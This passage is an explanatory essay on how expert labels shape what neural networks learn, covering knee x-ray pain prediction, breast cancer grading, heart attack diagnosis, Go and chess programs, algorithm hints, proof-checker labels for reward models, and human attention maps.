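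The team also divided the network's score into five bands, each with as many knees as the corresponding grade. The banded score still explained 15% of the variation in pain, so the network's advantage didn't come from a finer scale. The bands matched the radiologists' grades on only 49% of knees.

This evidence doesn't show whether the network uses features that radiologists have never named. The human readings are coarse, most came from a single reader, and some zeros mean "not examined", so part of the unexplained 27% could come from familiar features that the network measures more precisely. Either way, the recorded labels omit information that matters to patients.

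For about a fifth of observations, radiologists had also scored an MRI scan, which shows cartilage and other soft tissue. Together, those scores and the recorded x-ray features explained 16% of the variation in pain. The network, using only the x-ray, explained 20% on the same knees. The 16% figure is the closest available estimate of how well a strict bottleneck would predict pain. A bottleneck that predicted every human label perfectly and combined them in a simple sum would reach about 16%, even with MRI scores that an x-ray network wouldn't normally have. A more flexible combination might do better. Koh and colleagues didn't train their bottleneck on pain, so nobody has made the direct comparison on these patients.

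### Beer, clinics and body weight

X-rays contain traces of many things besides the state of a joint. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network that identified which clinic an x-ray from this dataset came from with over 95% accuracy. Patients and outcomes differed between clinics, so recognising the clinic could help a network predict an outcome without using information about the knee. According to Dartmouth Health, researchers there also trained networks on these x-rays to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. They tried to remove the misleading signals, with only marginal success.

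The team checked whether the pain network relied on such shortcuts by training it on four of the five recruitment sites and testing it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. Recognising a clinic from the training data couldn't help the network at a site it had never seen. The network's predictions explained 13% of the variation in pain on average, compared with 10% for the grade, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. The original network had accounted for 43% of the gap, so some of its advantage may have come from features of particular sites, though training on fewer patients could also explain the drop.

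Other shortcuts would work at every clinic. Heavier people, for example, tend to have more knee pain, and body weight probably shows on an x-ray. But the network predicted pain better than the grade did within each of four weight bands. When the pain equation also included age, sex, body weight, past injuries, smoking and several other patient characteristics, the network's coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.77. Adding only race, income and education lowered it to 0.83. The network had therefore picked up some information about who the patients were, but most of its ability to predict pain remained. All of these checks used people from a single American study, so the result still needs testing elsewhere.

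### Human labels inside the pain network

It would be easy to read the two studies as a contest between human concepts and outcomes. But the pain network learned from human labels too. Its training minimised

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × the sum over 19 readings of (reading − predicted reading)²

To guide the network toward medically meaningful features, the team added an auxiliary loss on the 19 readings, which were the grade and the 18 features. The network used to show the grade's failings was therefore trained partly on the grade.

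Some of those targets were systematically wrong. For people whose knees never reached grade 2, the team filled in the missing readings with zeros, as Koh and colleagues did. Training therefore treated 16 of the 18 features, all but the two for joint narrowing, as absent in these people. If a small bone spur in a low-grade knee caused pain, training on the pain score would push the network to detect the spur, even though the auxiliary target marked it as absent.

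The way the team chose λ gave some protection against the pull of a wrong target, which the theory section worked out for a single number. They searched for the training settings, including λ, that predicted pain with the lowest error in a separate group of patients. If the labels had seriously harmed the pain predictions, the search should have led to a small λ. But the search minimised average error, and only 17% of the people used for training and tuning were Black, so the λ that worked best overall could still have suppressed signals that mattered mainly for them.

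No reported experiment shows whether these labels helped or hurt, because the team didn't publish results for the same network with λ set to zero. The nearest comparison comes from *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023), which trained a network of the same type on pain scores from the same patient study, without any radiologist features. That network explained 14% of the variation in pain, compared with 16% for the network with the auxiliary loss.

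The two networks differed in other ways that could account for the gap. Hill and colleagues shrank each image to 224 pixels on a side, compared with 1,024 in the earlier study, and showed their network one knee at a time. The earlier team used an image of both knees, because a difference between them might indicate pain, and averaged five networks. But Hill's team had more data, about 52,900 pairs of x-rays and pain scores. The two teams also tested on different patients. Hill's result shows that a network can extract a similar amount of information about pain without human feature labels, but it doesn't show how useful the labels are.

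Koh and colleagues tested an auxiliary loss on knees, and it lowered the error from 0.443 to 0.425 compared with an otherwise similar network. But they were predicting the grade, so the same circularity applies. A proper test would train the pain network with and without the feature labels on identical images, then compare the two versions' error on pain and the share of the racial gap each accounts for. A third version could leave out the invented zeros and train only on readings a radiologist had made.

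### How far to trust a pain score

Patients' reports of pain also contain errors, since the same person can give different scores for a knee that hasn't changed. Hill and colleagues note that a score must change by at least 20 points before one can be confident the change is real. By the usual formula for that threshold, the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The scores in the dataset have a standard deviation of about 16, so random error makes up roughly a fifth of their variance (7.2²/16.2² ≈ 0.20).

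Errors of this kind average out in training, although they lower a network's measured score. They can't account for the 84% of the variation that even the better network leaves unexplained. Most of that variation must come from things that a single x-ray doesn't show, such as damage to soft tissue, other illnesses and stress, or from things that the networks failed to find.

Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, used another group of patients and tried to get a steadier measure of pain. They asked about frequent knee pain once, and also identified people who reported it on three occasions in the two weeks before the x-ray. They studied image features because x-rays may seem weakly related to pain only when researchers leave out the features that best separate painful knees from painless ones. The same idea motivated the later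 networks.

A consistent difference in how groups report pain would be more serious than day-to-day noise. If one group used lower numbers than another for the same sensation, a network that could guess the group from the x-ray would learn to predict the reporting habit. The checks for race and income make this an unlikely explanation for the whole result, especially since the network predicted pain better than the grade did within each group. But the checks can't show what caused the 57% of the racial gap that the network left unexplained.

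Hill and colleagues' network also illustrates how a poor predictor can have high accuracy. It was 96% accurate at predicting whether a knee scored worse than 50, which indicates severe pain. Only 472 of the 10,699 test knees were that painful, and the network identified 4 of them. Answering "no" every time would also have been 96% accurate.

The most interesting result concerns knees whose pain doesn't match their grade. By a standard cut-off, 710 of the 3,668 knees with grade 0, the lowest, were painful, and the network identified 404 of them. It also identified 13 of the 88 knees that had the highest grade but little pain. However, the paper doesn't report how many painless grade 0 knees the network wrongly flagged. With a slightly different cut-off on all the knees, it flagged 62% of the painful ones and 39% of the others, which is better than guessing but far from accurate enough to diagnose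 a patient.

Neither team could say which features its network used. The earlier team covered small regions of an image and measured how the prediction changed. This showed that the joint and its surroundings mattered most, but not what the network detected there. Until someone finds out, radiologists can't add the missing features to their list, and developers can't use them to build a better bottleneck.

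Even so, the choice of measure could affect treatment, because doctors are more likely to offer a knee replacement to patients with a high grade. The 2021 team simulated a rule that considers patients for surgery if they have both severe pain and a severe-looking knee. Replacing the radiologist's grade with the network's score, while keeping the number of severe-looking knees the same, raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The team calls this analysis speculative. The simulation predicts who would qualify, but a trial would be needed to show whether surgery relieves their pain.

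### Tissue that the cancer grade leaves out

In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (2011), Beck, Sangoi and colleagues used patients' survival, which is harder to misreport than pain, to test a grading system older than the knee scale. Pathologists grade breast cancer by looking at the tumour's epithelial cells, the ones that have become cancerous. They judge whether the cells form tubes, how abnormal the nuclei look and how many cells are dividing. Two doctors proposed this combination in 1928. Later versions refined the scoring but kept the same three features, none of which concerns the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells.

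Beck and colleagues built a system that measured 6,642 features of each microscope image, covering both kinds of tissue and the spatial relations between them. They fitted a formula to these features to predict whether a patient would be alive five years after surgery. With only 248 patients and thousands of features, an ordinary formula could have fitted the data perfectly by chance, so they used a method that penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. They tested the resulting formula on 286 patients from a different hospital.

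In the second group, patients whom the formula classed as high-risk died significantly sooner (p = 0.001), but local pathologists' grades showed no significant relation to survival (p = 0.29). The grade may still be useful. Beck and colleagues suggest that grading varied too much between pathologists, which would be a problem of inconsistency rather than a fault in the categories.

The individual features provide the evidence against the categories. Eleven of them stood out reliably in the first group of patients, and three of those described the stroma. A formula that used only these three predicted survival in the second group (p = 0.004), and so did one that used only the eight epithelial features (p = 0.02). The stromal result shows that tissue the official grade doesn't consider carries information about survival. The paper also concludes that the stromal features predict better than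 the epithelial ones, but a smaller p-value doesn't prove that. One of the three stromal features probably reflects inflammation, which earlier research had already linked to worse outcomes. Another linked large unbroken areas of stroma, like those in a healthy breast, to longer survival.

The system also relied on human labels. Before it could measure the stroma, it had to learn to tell stroma from epithelium, using small patches that a pathologist had labelled by hand in 158 images. When Beck and colleagues trained this part only on images from the first hospital, instead of both, the final formula no longer significantly predicted survival at the second.

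Those labels, however, identified what was in the image, and survival data determined which parts mattered. The traditional grade fixes both in advance. A pathologist can correctly distinguish two tissues but be wrong about which one matters for the patient, so a model can benefit from the pathologist's tissue labels without learning that mistake. Dawes favoured the same division of labour, in which experts supply the observations and a formula combines them.

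The samples were discs of tissue only 0.6 millimetres across, and tissue varies within a tumour. The system put two discs from the same patient in the same risk group only 69% of the time. Its predictions were no better than chance for patients with only one disc, but much better for those with several. Larger samples might therefore change which features seem important.

### Choosing what counts as a heart attack

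The knee grade and the cancer grade are opinions about images. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data rarely measure either the patient's condition or the outcome perfectly. They add that an algorithm trained to predict a doctor's opinion, such as a diagnosis, will reproduce the doctor's mistakes and can magnify them by applying them to many more patients.

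Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, add that the recorded diagnosis may differ from what the doctor would conclude after reflection. An algorithm that automates a radiologist predicts what the radiologist writes in the moment, though its developers hope to capture the more considered judgment. Reflection can correct a slip, but it is less likely to correct a mistaken belief that the doctor learned in medical school.

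Heart attack diagnosis shows how the choice of label affects what a model can learn. When someone arrives at a hospital with chest pain, staff record an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. If one part of the tracing, the ST segment, is raised in a particular pattern, doctors diagnose a STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction) and immediately try to open the affected artery. They use the pattern as a stand-in for a suddenly blocked artery, but some blocked arteries don't produce it, and some patients have it for other reasons.

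In their slides for *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan ask whether a model should predict a variable such as the raised ST segment or the level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. They describe the underlying condition as a blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A model trained to predict the STEMI label would learn to recognise the official pattern. Blocked arteries without that pattern would count as negative examples during training, so the model would miss those patients even if it reproduced the rule perfectly.

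The alternative is to train the electrocardiogram model on blockages that doctors have confirmed by angiography, an x-ray of the arteries after an injection of dye. Such a model can use subtler patterns in the tracing. A comparison with the STEMI rule has to score both against the angiogram, because scoring them against the STEMI label would count blockages that only the model finds as false alarms. The comparison should also hold the number of false alarms equal, because a model can always find more blockages by flagging more patients.

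An angiogram is better evidence of a blocked artery than a pattern on a tracing, but it is also imperfect. An artery can reopen before the examination, which makes a model that correctly detected the blockage look wrong. More importantly, doctors don't order an angiogram for every patient.

### When the outcome depends on the doctor

If doctors test only the patients they suspect of having a heart attack, the results provide no direct evidence about the rest. Labelling untested patients as healthy would bring the doctors' judgement back into the training data. Patients with unusual symptoms whom doctors habitually send home would become negative examples without ever having been tested.

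In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used an algorithm to study doctors' decisions about which patients to test for a heart attack. The algorithm estimated each patient's risk, and they looked for cases where the doctor's decision didn't fit that risk. The algorithm could be wrong in these cases, since a doctor at the bedside can see things that the records leave out, so they checked what happened to the patients. They used test results for the patients who were tested and looked for later signs of a missed heart attack in those who weren't.

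They found that doctors tested many predictably low-risk patients who gained nothing from the test, and left some predictably high-risk patients untested. A model trained to imitate the doctors' decisions would have learned both errors. A model trained only on test results would have learned little about the patients whom doctors wrongly sent home without a test.

Other outcomes depend on who gets care. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* describes an algorithm that American hospitals used to identify patients who needed extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for illness. At the same predicted risk, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, so the algorithm was less likely to identify them as needing more care. The costs came from records and not from doctors' labels, but spending measures the treatment people receive, which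 can be less than they need.

The recent study *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction* trained a network to predict whether patients about to have one knee replaced would need the other replaced within five years. Among knees with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the rate of surgery roughly tripled with each standard deviation increase in predicted risk. After adjustment for the network's prediction, the grade had almost no association with surgery. However, another model had assigned these grades, and a radiologist's grades might have added more information.

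A knee replacement is a definite event, but it happens only when a patient wants it and a surgeon, who looks at x-rays, agrees. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, Black patients had 22% lower odds of having knee surgery despite reporting more pain. A network that predicts operations may therefore learn partly what damages a knee and partly whom surgeons choose to treat. Pain scores don't depend on a surgeon's decision, and the pain network from the 2021 study also predicted which patients would be in severe pain at later visits, even among those who started with the same pain score. Reported pain and surgery have different sources of error, so a feature that predicts both would be harder to dismiss as an error in either.

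## Games, algorithms and proofs, where answers can be checked without a person

Games, algorithms and proofs have clearer right answers than medical outcomes such as pain scores, which vary from day to day, or knee replacements, which depend partly on the surgeon. In the board game Go, the rules alone settle who won. A short program can check whether a list is in order, and a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof line by line. These checks don't rely on expert opinion, so they can expose a mistake even if every expert makes it. Researchers can still train a network on human labels, such as the moves that good players chose or the steps of a textbook method, and use the checks to see how those labels affect it.

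### Go moves from people and from self-play

A move in Go is a step toward a result that comes much later, so training a network to copy people's moves is a lot like training it on step labels. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained two networks of the same design. One learned from people's games. The other belonged to AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, training minimised

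(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of that result, p is the probability it gives to a move, and π is the target for that move. The sum runs over all possible moves.

For the human-trained network, the target π was 1 for the move the person played and 0 for every other move. For AlphaGo Zero, π came from a search. In each position the program explored 1,600 continuations, guided by its current network, and the search usually picked much stronger moves than the network did alone. The network then learned to prefer those moves, which made the next search better. Both networks had a target for every move, so the experiment compares human targets with computed ones and doesn't test what happens without step-by-step targets.

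Scoring the two networks by their agreement with professional players would have favored the weaker one. The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero predicted 49.0% after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting training.

Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won the professional games. But their table gives it a higher error than AlphaGo Zero, 0.207 compared with 0.177. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because they gave the game result only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games. The training games also came from amateurs, so part of the gap in playing strength may be due to the weaker play the network learned from.

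AlphaGo Master had the same network design and self-play method as AlphaGo Zero, but it learned from human games before self-play and also used hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. A lead of 327 points means winning about 87% of games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 out of 100 in a match between them. The match doesn't separate the effect of the human games from that of the hand-designed features. Still, AlphaGo Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting from human moves hadn't kept it at a human level.

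AlphaGo Zero's more famous 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is poor evidence about the effect of human data because AlphaGo Lee had an older network design. When Silver and colleagues tested two changes to that design separately, each raised the rating by about 600 points.

### Moves outside the textbooks

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several standard corner sequences. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most was one that professionals also use, but it later played a new variation more often. It also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are chains of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

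Silver and colleagues call the new corner sequences "previously unknown". They don't report that experts had considered and rejected them, so this is evidence of a gap in expert knowledge, not of a false belief.

The best-known surprise was move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which startled both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo's networks had learned from human moves before they learned from self-play, so a network trained on human labels can depart from them if it goes on to learn from results.

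Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge of this kind inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. When AlphaZero considers a position, its search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a set of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

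at every move, where z⁺ is the network's internal activity along the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity along a rejected one. Among all the weights that satisfied this, they took those with the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. The result is a candidate concept, something that the preferred line has more of. Nobody had to name it beforehand.

The researchers then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if examples of it helped another AI system learn to play similar positions. To judge whether it was new, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the internal activity covered for each set. In two of the later layers, AlphaZero's games covered more directions, and the researchers discarded concepts that didn't rely on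 the extra ones.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on Black, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

After studying examples like this one, four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there were only four players and the score measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than games won. AlphaZero is the stronger player overall, but its move in a given position may not be the best one.

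Human chess concepts cover much of what these networks compute. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many close matches between human concepts and AlphaZero's internals, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level, and found that concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may still hold those concepts in a form that this method doesn't detect.

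None of these chess studies trained a network to match human concepts. They suggest what a list of human concepts would leave out, but they don't measure how much worse a network would play if its designers forced it to use that list.

### When correct steps get in the way

In most of the experiments so far, a human label could do harm because it was wrong. The CLRS benchmark, named after a standard algorithms textbook, contains 30 classic algorithms for tasks such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network of roads. For each algorithm it supplies "hints", the intermediate states that the algorithm passes through. In bubble sort, for example, a hint gives the current order of the list and the two items to compare next. The hints are always correct, so if they do harm, the cause must be the sequence of steps they prescribe or the way the network uses them.

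*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) compared networks trained with and without hints on 18 of these tasks. The networks were trained on problems with at most 16 items and tested on problems with 64 to see whether they had learned a method that also works on larger problems. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | No hints, standard | Hints, standard | Hints, Hint-ReLIC | No hints, redesigned |
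|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| Insertion sort | 77.3 | 75.3 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| Strongly connected components | 57.6 | 38.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Topological sort | 84.3 | 87.3 | 96.6 | 94.6 |
| Shortest paths between all pairs | 40.8 | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 |
| Depth-first search | 33.9 | 39.7 | – | 34.5 |

The standard use of hints gave a lower score than no hints on 12 of the 18 tasks. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, but on heapsort the score fell by more than half.

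Sorting shows how a correct method can be a bad one for a network. The network's answer is a pointer from each number to the one that should come just before it. Insertion sort places one number at a time. But these networks update every number at once, so they could find each number's predecessor directly, by picking the largest number smaller than it. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked how early the networks settled on their final pointers. Without hints, almost all the pointers were in place after the first few steps. With hints, the pointers settled more gradually, as they do in insertion sort.

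The researchers also found that the pointers they read from the part of the network that predicted hints often differed from the pointers in the final output. The network may have learned to predict hints as a separate task, much as a network with an auxiliary loss can fit a human target in one set of units and compute its answer in others.

In the standard version with hints, the network predicts a hint at each step and feeds the prediction into the next step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept this loop in their redesigned network but removed the hints, so what it passed to the next step no longer had to match one. They also removed information about each item's position in the list on tasks where position doesn't affect the answer. The new network beat the standard version with hints on 14 of the 18 tasks. Counting the four kinds of sorting as one task gives 11 of 15, which is fairer because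 a single model without hints produced all four sorting scores. Some of the apparent value of hints may therefore have come from the extra computation, as with the irrelevant search records in the maze experiment.

People can also supervise a network's internals with correct information about what matters to the answer, without prescribing a procedure. For example, any method that sorts by comparing items should treat the lists 3, 1, 2 and 30, 10, 20 in the same way, because their items are in the same relative order. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova added a training target that rewarded the network for similar internal activity on such pairs, and its sorting score rose from 90.7 to 98.7.

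Hints can still help when they are used well, as in Hint-ReLIC, a method from Bevilacqua and colleagues. A step of bubble sort depends only on the two items it compares, so the method trains the network to take the same step whatever the rest of the list contains. Hint-ReLIC scored higher than the better of the two new versions without hints on 10 of the 17 tasks where scores for both exist. On shortest paths between all pairs, it led by 30 points. For depth-first search, which explores a maze by following one path until it has to back up, Bevilacqua's team reached a perfect score with a simpler technique, while networks without hints scored about 34. That task may leave less room for a parallel shortcut, because each move depends on where the search has already been.

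Even a test that a computer scores can overstate what a network has learned. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova cite work by Mahdavi and colleagues on networks with almost perfect scores. When Mahdavi and colleagues generated the test problems differently, they found that the networks had relied on similarities between the training and test data instead of carrying out the algorithm.

### Step labels from a proof checker

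The hints in CLRS follow one fixed algorithm. A formal checker can assess whatever steps a model writes, so it might replace the people who label steps in mathematics. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the checkers Z3, which decides whether logical statements can all be true together, and Isabelle, which checks mathematical proofs.

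Their simplest example, put into words, goes as follows. If it rains, the road floods. If the road floods, the bus is late. It is raining. A model concludes that the bus is late, in two steps:

1. It is raining, and rain floods the road, so the road is flooded.
2. The road is flooded, and rain floods the road, so the bus is late.

For each step, the solver looks for a situation in which everything the step relies on is true but its conclusion is false. It finds none for step 1, so that step is correct. It finds one for step 2, in which the road is flooded and the bus is on time, because the step cites the wrong rule. The final answer is still right, so outcome supervision would give this solution full marks, and a human labeller who knows that the bus is late could easily miss the mistake.

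Kamoi and colleagues had two small language models write formal solutions to logic puzzles and proofs for school mathematics problems, and labelled 40,000 of the steps in this way. Half of these steps were wrong. They then trained process reward models on the labels and tested them on ordinary problems written in English. The table gives scores before and after training. The first two columns show how often the model picked a right answer from seven attempts. The last column is a ranking score for telling right steps from wrong ones, on which guessing would give 50.

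| Model trained as scorer | Picking answers, logic | Picking answers, mathematics | Judging steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 → 50.6 | 53.0 → 54.7 | 67.4 → 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.2 → 56.6 | 64.8 → 66.2 | 75.9 → 85.8 |

The scorers got much better at judging steps but only slightly better at picking answers. Human experts had labelled the steps in the test, ProcessBench, so labels from a machine made the scorers agree more with people on problems in ordinary language. Experts find such labelling hard too. According to Kamoi and colleagues, 30% of the solutions were dropped from ProcessBench because annotators disagreed too often.

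The table compares the new scorers with the same models before any training as scorers, so it doesn't show that formal labels are better than human ones. On six other tests, some far from logic and mathematics, the new scorers did about as well as existing ones trained on human or sampled labels, which cost much more to collect. *LeanPRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to proofs written in ordinary language, using the proof checker Lean as the basis for supervising individual steps.

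A formal label also has a narrower meaning than a human one. The people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues judged whether each step was reasonable as well as correct. Z3 checks only whether a step is valid, so it accepts valid steps in an odd approach, but also valid steps that lead nowhere.

### An exponent that many experts expected to be 2

Matrix multiplication shows why it can matter that a checker isn't influenced by what people expect. Two matrices with n rows and n columns have a product with n² entries, and computing each entry separately takes about n³ multiplications in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to share work between entries that needs only about n^2.81 multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. Decades of work had brought the known upper limit on ω down to about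 2.371 by 2024, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Since a method has to write out all n² entries, ω can't be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) traced people's unproven opinions about an exponent of 2 to their sense of how the world should be.

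In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4. Human researchers soon re-proved the result in several ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit version of the method. One team also showed that this kind of argument could never get below 9/4. People who expected ω to be 2 could still reasonably wait for a better argument until 24 November, when OpenAI released a proof that no method does better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows therefore takes a billion operations, rather than the 100 million that an exponent of 2 would give.

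The second proof works by contradiction. It shows that a faster algorithm would let someone repeatedly compress certain networks, which test whether all the items in a list are different. The compression would eventually make these networks smaller than the minimum size established by a separate result. Most of the 111 pages go into constructing the compression.

Suppose that in 2021 a developer had hired specialists to label the steps of attempted proofs about ω, and had trained a process reward model on their labels. Suppose also that the model scored two 50-step proofs, a valid one that ω is above 2 and a flawed one that it equals 2, and gave 0.98 to 49 of the steps in each. The valid proof's remaining step implies that ω cannot equal 2, and it gets 0.2 because the specialists doubted such claims. The flawed proof's remaining step contains a subtle error but points toward the expected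 answer, and it gets 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.07 for the valid proof and 0.33 for the flawed one, so the flawed proof would rank higher.

These scores are invented for illustration and don't come from a training experiment, and the history of this problem doesn't show that step labels would have stopped a model from finding the proof. Careful specialists would check whether each step follows from the previous ones, regardless of the conclusion it leads to. That gets harder when a step takes days to check, or when labellers must judge whether a step makes progress, since their answer then depends on what they think is true. Labellers working on an open problem also have no answer key to correct them. A proof checker doesn't need one, because it applies the same rules whether a proof concludes that ω is 9/4 or 2.

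### What a checker leaves to people

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure the statement is the one they meant. OpenAI's main theorem about ω covers methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide. Maier points out that the version checked in Lean leaves out division. The gap is small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems, such as the real numbers. But Lean could not have detected the gap, because the proof of the narrower statement is valid, so a person had to compare the two statements.

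A formal statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. If a definition accidentally rules out every possible network, then "every such network is large" is automatically true. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) guards against this for the result on networks that test lists for duplicates. The auditors rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through two separate checking programs. They also constructed networks of moderate size that do the task, so the lower limit applies to networks that exist.

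Human misconceptions can return when people translate problems into formal language. In the earlier jacket problem, someone who combines the 25% discount and the 10% tax into a 15% discount would write the final price as 80 × (1 − 0.25 + 0.10). A checker would confirm that this equals $68, and every step label would be correct, but the jacket costs $66. If many translators make the same mistake, a model trained on the checked steps will learn it.

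*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes the same weakness in a system that answers questions by running a chain of small programs and checking each program's output. The first program turns ordinary text into structured data. If it misreads the text, the later checks will not detect the error, because they assume the data is correct. Bhat therefore requires every piece of text in the data to be an exact quotation from the source. This prevents invented content, but the program can still attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker.

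Most tasks don't allow even this much checking. Bhat limits the method to tasks whose intermediate results a program can test, such as writing code or calling software tools in the right order, and makes no claims for tasks such as summarising, where quality depends on judgement. Reading an x-ray also has no fixed set of rules to check against. The results of Kamoi and colleagues suggest that scorers trained on formal labels may carry some skill over to such tasks. However, the scorers learn from those labels whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether a premise, such as a medical guideline, is out of date.

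## Studies in which human labels improved what the model learned

Software can't verify the label on a photograph the way it can verify a proof, but researchers can test a network on something other than the labels that shaped its internals. They can change the photographs, give the network a different task, or score it against facts such as how many objects a picture contains. On some of these tests, networks trained with human labels do clearly better than networks trained without them.

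### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built a version of the bird dataset with misleading backgrounds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place, giving each of the 200 species its own randomly chosen kind of place. In training, for example, every black-billed cuckoo appeared on a forest path. For the test they reshuffled the places, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops. A network that had learned to identify cuckoos by the forest path would now be wrong.

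| Network | Error on original photographs | Error on moved birds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | 45.2 points |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 28.3 points |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 25.3 points |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 24.2 points |

All three bottlenecks did worse than the standard network on the original photographs but beat it by at least 13 points on the moved birds. The models were scored on species, not on attribute labels, so the bottlenecks' advantage on the moved birds wasn't just a result of matching the human labels.

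The likely reason is that species share attributes. Each attribute on the list belongs to at least ten species, so birds with black wings appeared in training against at least ten unrelated kinds of place. A network can predict a species from the background by learning just one kind of place, but it would have to memorise all of those places to predict "black wings" that way. The wings themselves look much the same everywhere.

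The labels made the shortcut harder to learn but didn't remove it. Because of the species-wide vote, the background still predicted each attribute perfectly in training. The bottlenecks got about 7% of the attributes wrong on the moved birds, or 8 per bird, roughly twice as many as on the original photographs. They still misidentified almost half the birds.

Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary list of concepts might not help. If the list had included "lives in forests", the labels would have pushed the network back toward using the background. They also don't report how the network with an auxiliary loss, which was the most accurate on the original photographs, did on the moved birds. It is therefore unclear whether the auxiliary loss would have been enough or whether the network has to compute its answer from the concepts.

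### Training a network to look where people look

Showing a network which parts of an image matter is a more direct way to keep it from relying on the background. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from an online game in which a player clicks to reveal parts of a picture so that a partner, in this case a neural network, can recognise the object. The clicks give a map of the regions that people think matter, and the dataset has maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. People mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel.

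A network has a comparable map, which shows how strongly its output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Fel and colleagues used the mismatch between the two maps as an auxiliary loss. They measured it at several levels of blur, so the network didn't have to match the clicks pixel by pixel. They expressed each network's agreement with people as a percentage of the agreement between people. For a vision transformer, this rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. Two older networks improved by similar amounts. A fourth, EfficientNetB0, matched people's maps much better after training with this loss but was hardly any more accurate.

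The gain in accuracy is good but imperfect evidence, because ImageNet's own labels contain many human errors. Part of the transformer's gain could also come from how the researchers trained it. They describe checking that their training settings alone didn't improve the two older networks, but they don't describe the same check for the transformer.

Fel and colleagues also tested the networks on a task they hadn't trained them for, deciding whether a picture shows an animal when only part of it is visible. The retrained transformer needed less of the picture than the ordinary one. But the researchers revealed the pixels in the order people had ranked them, which favours a network trained to look at those pixels.

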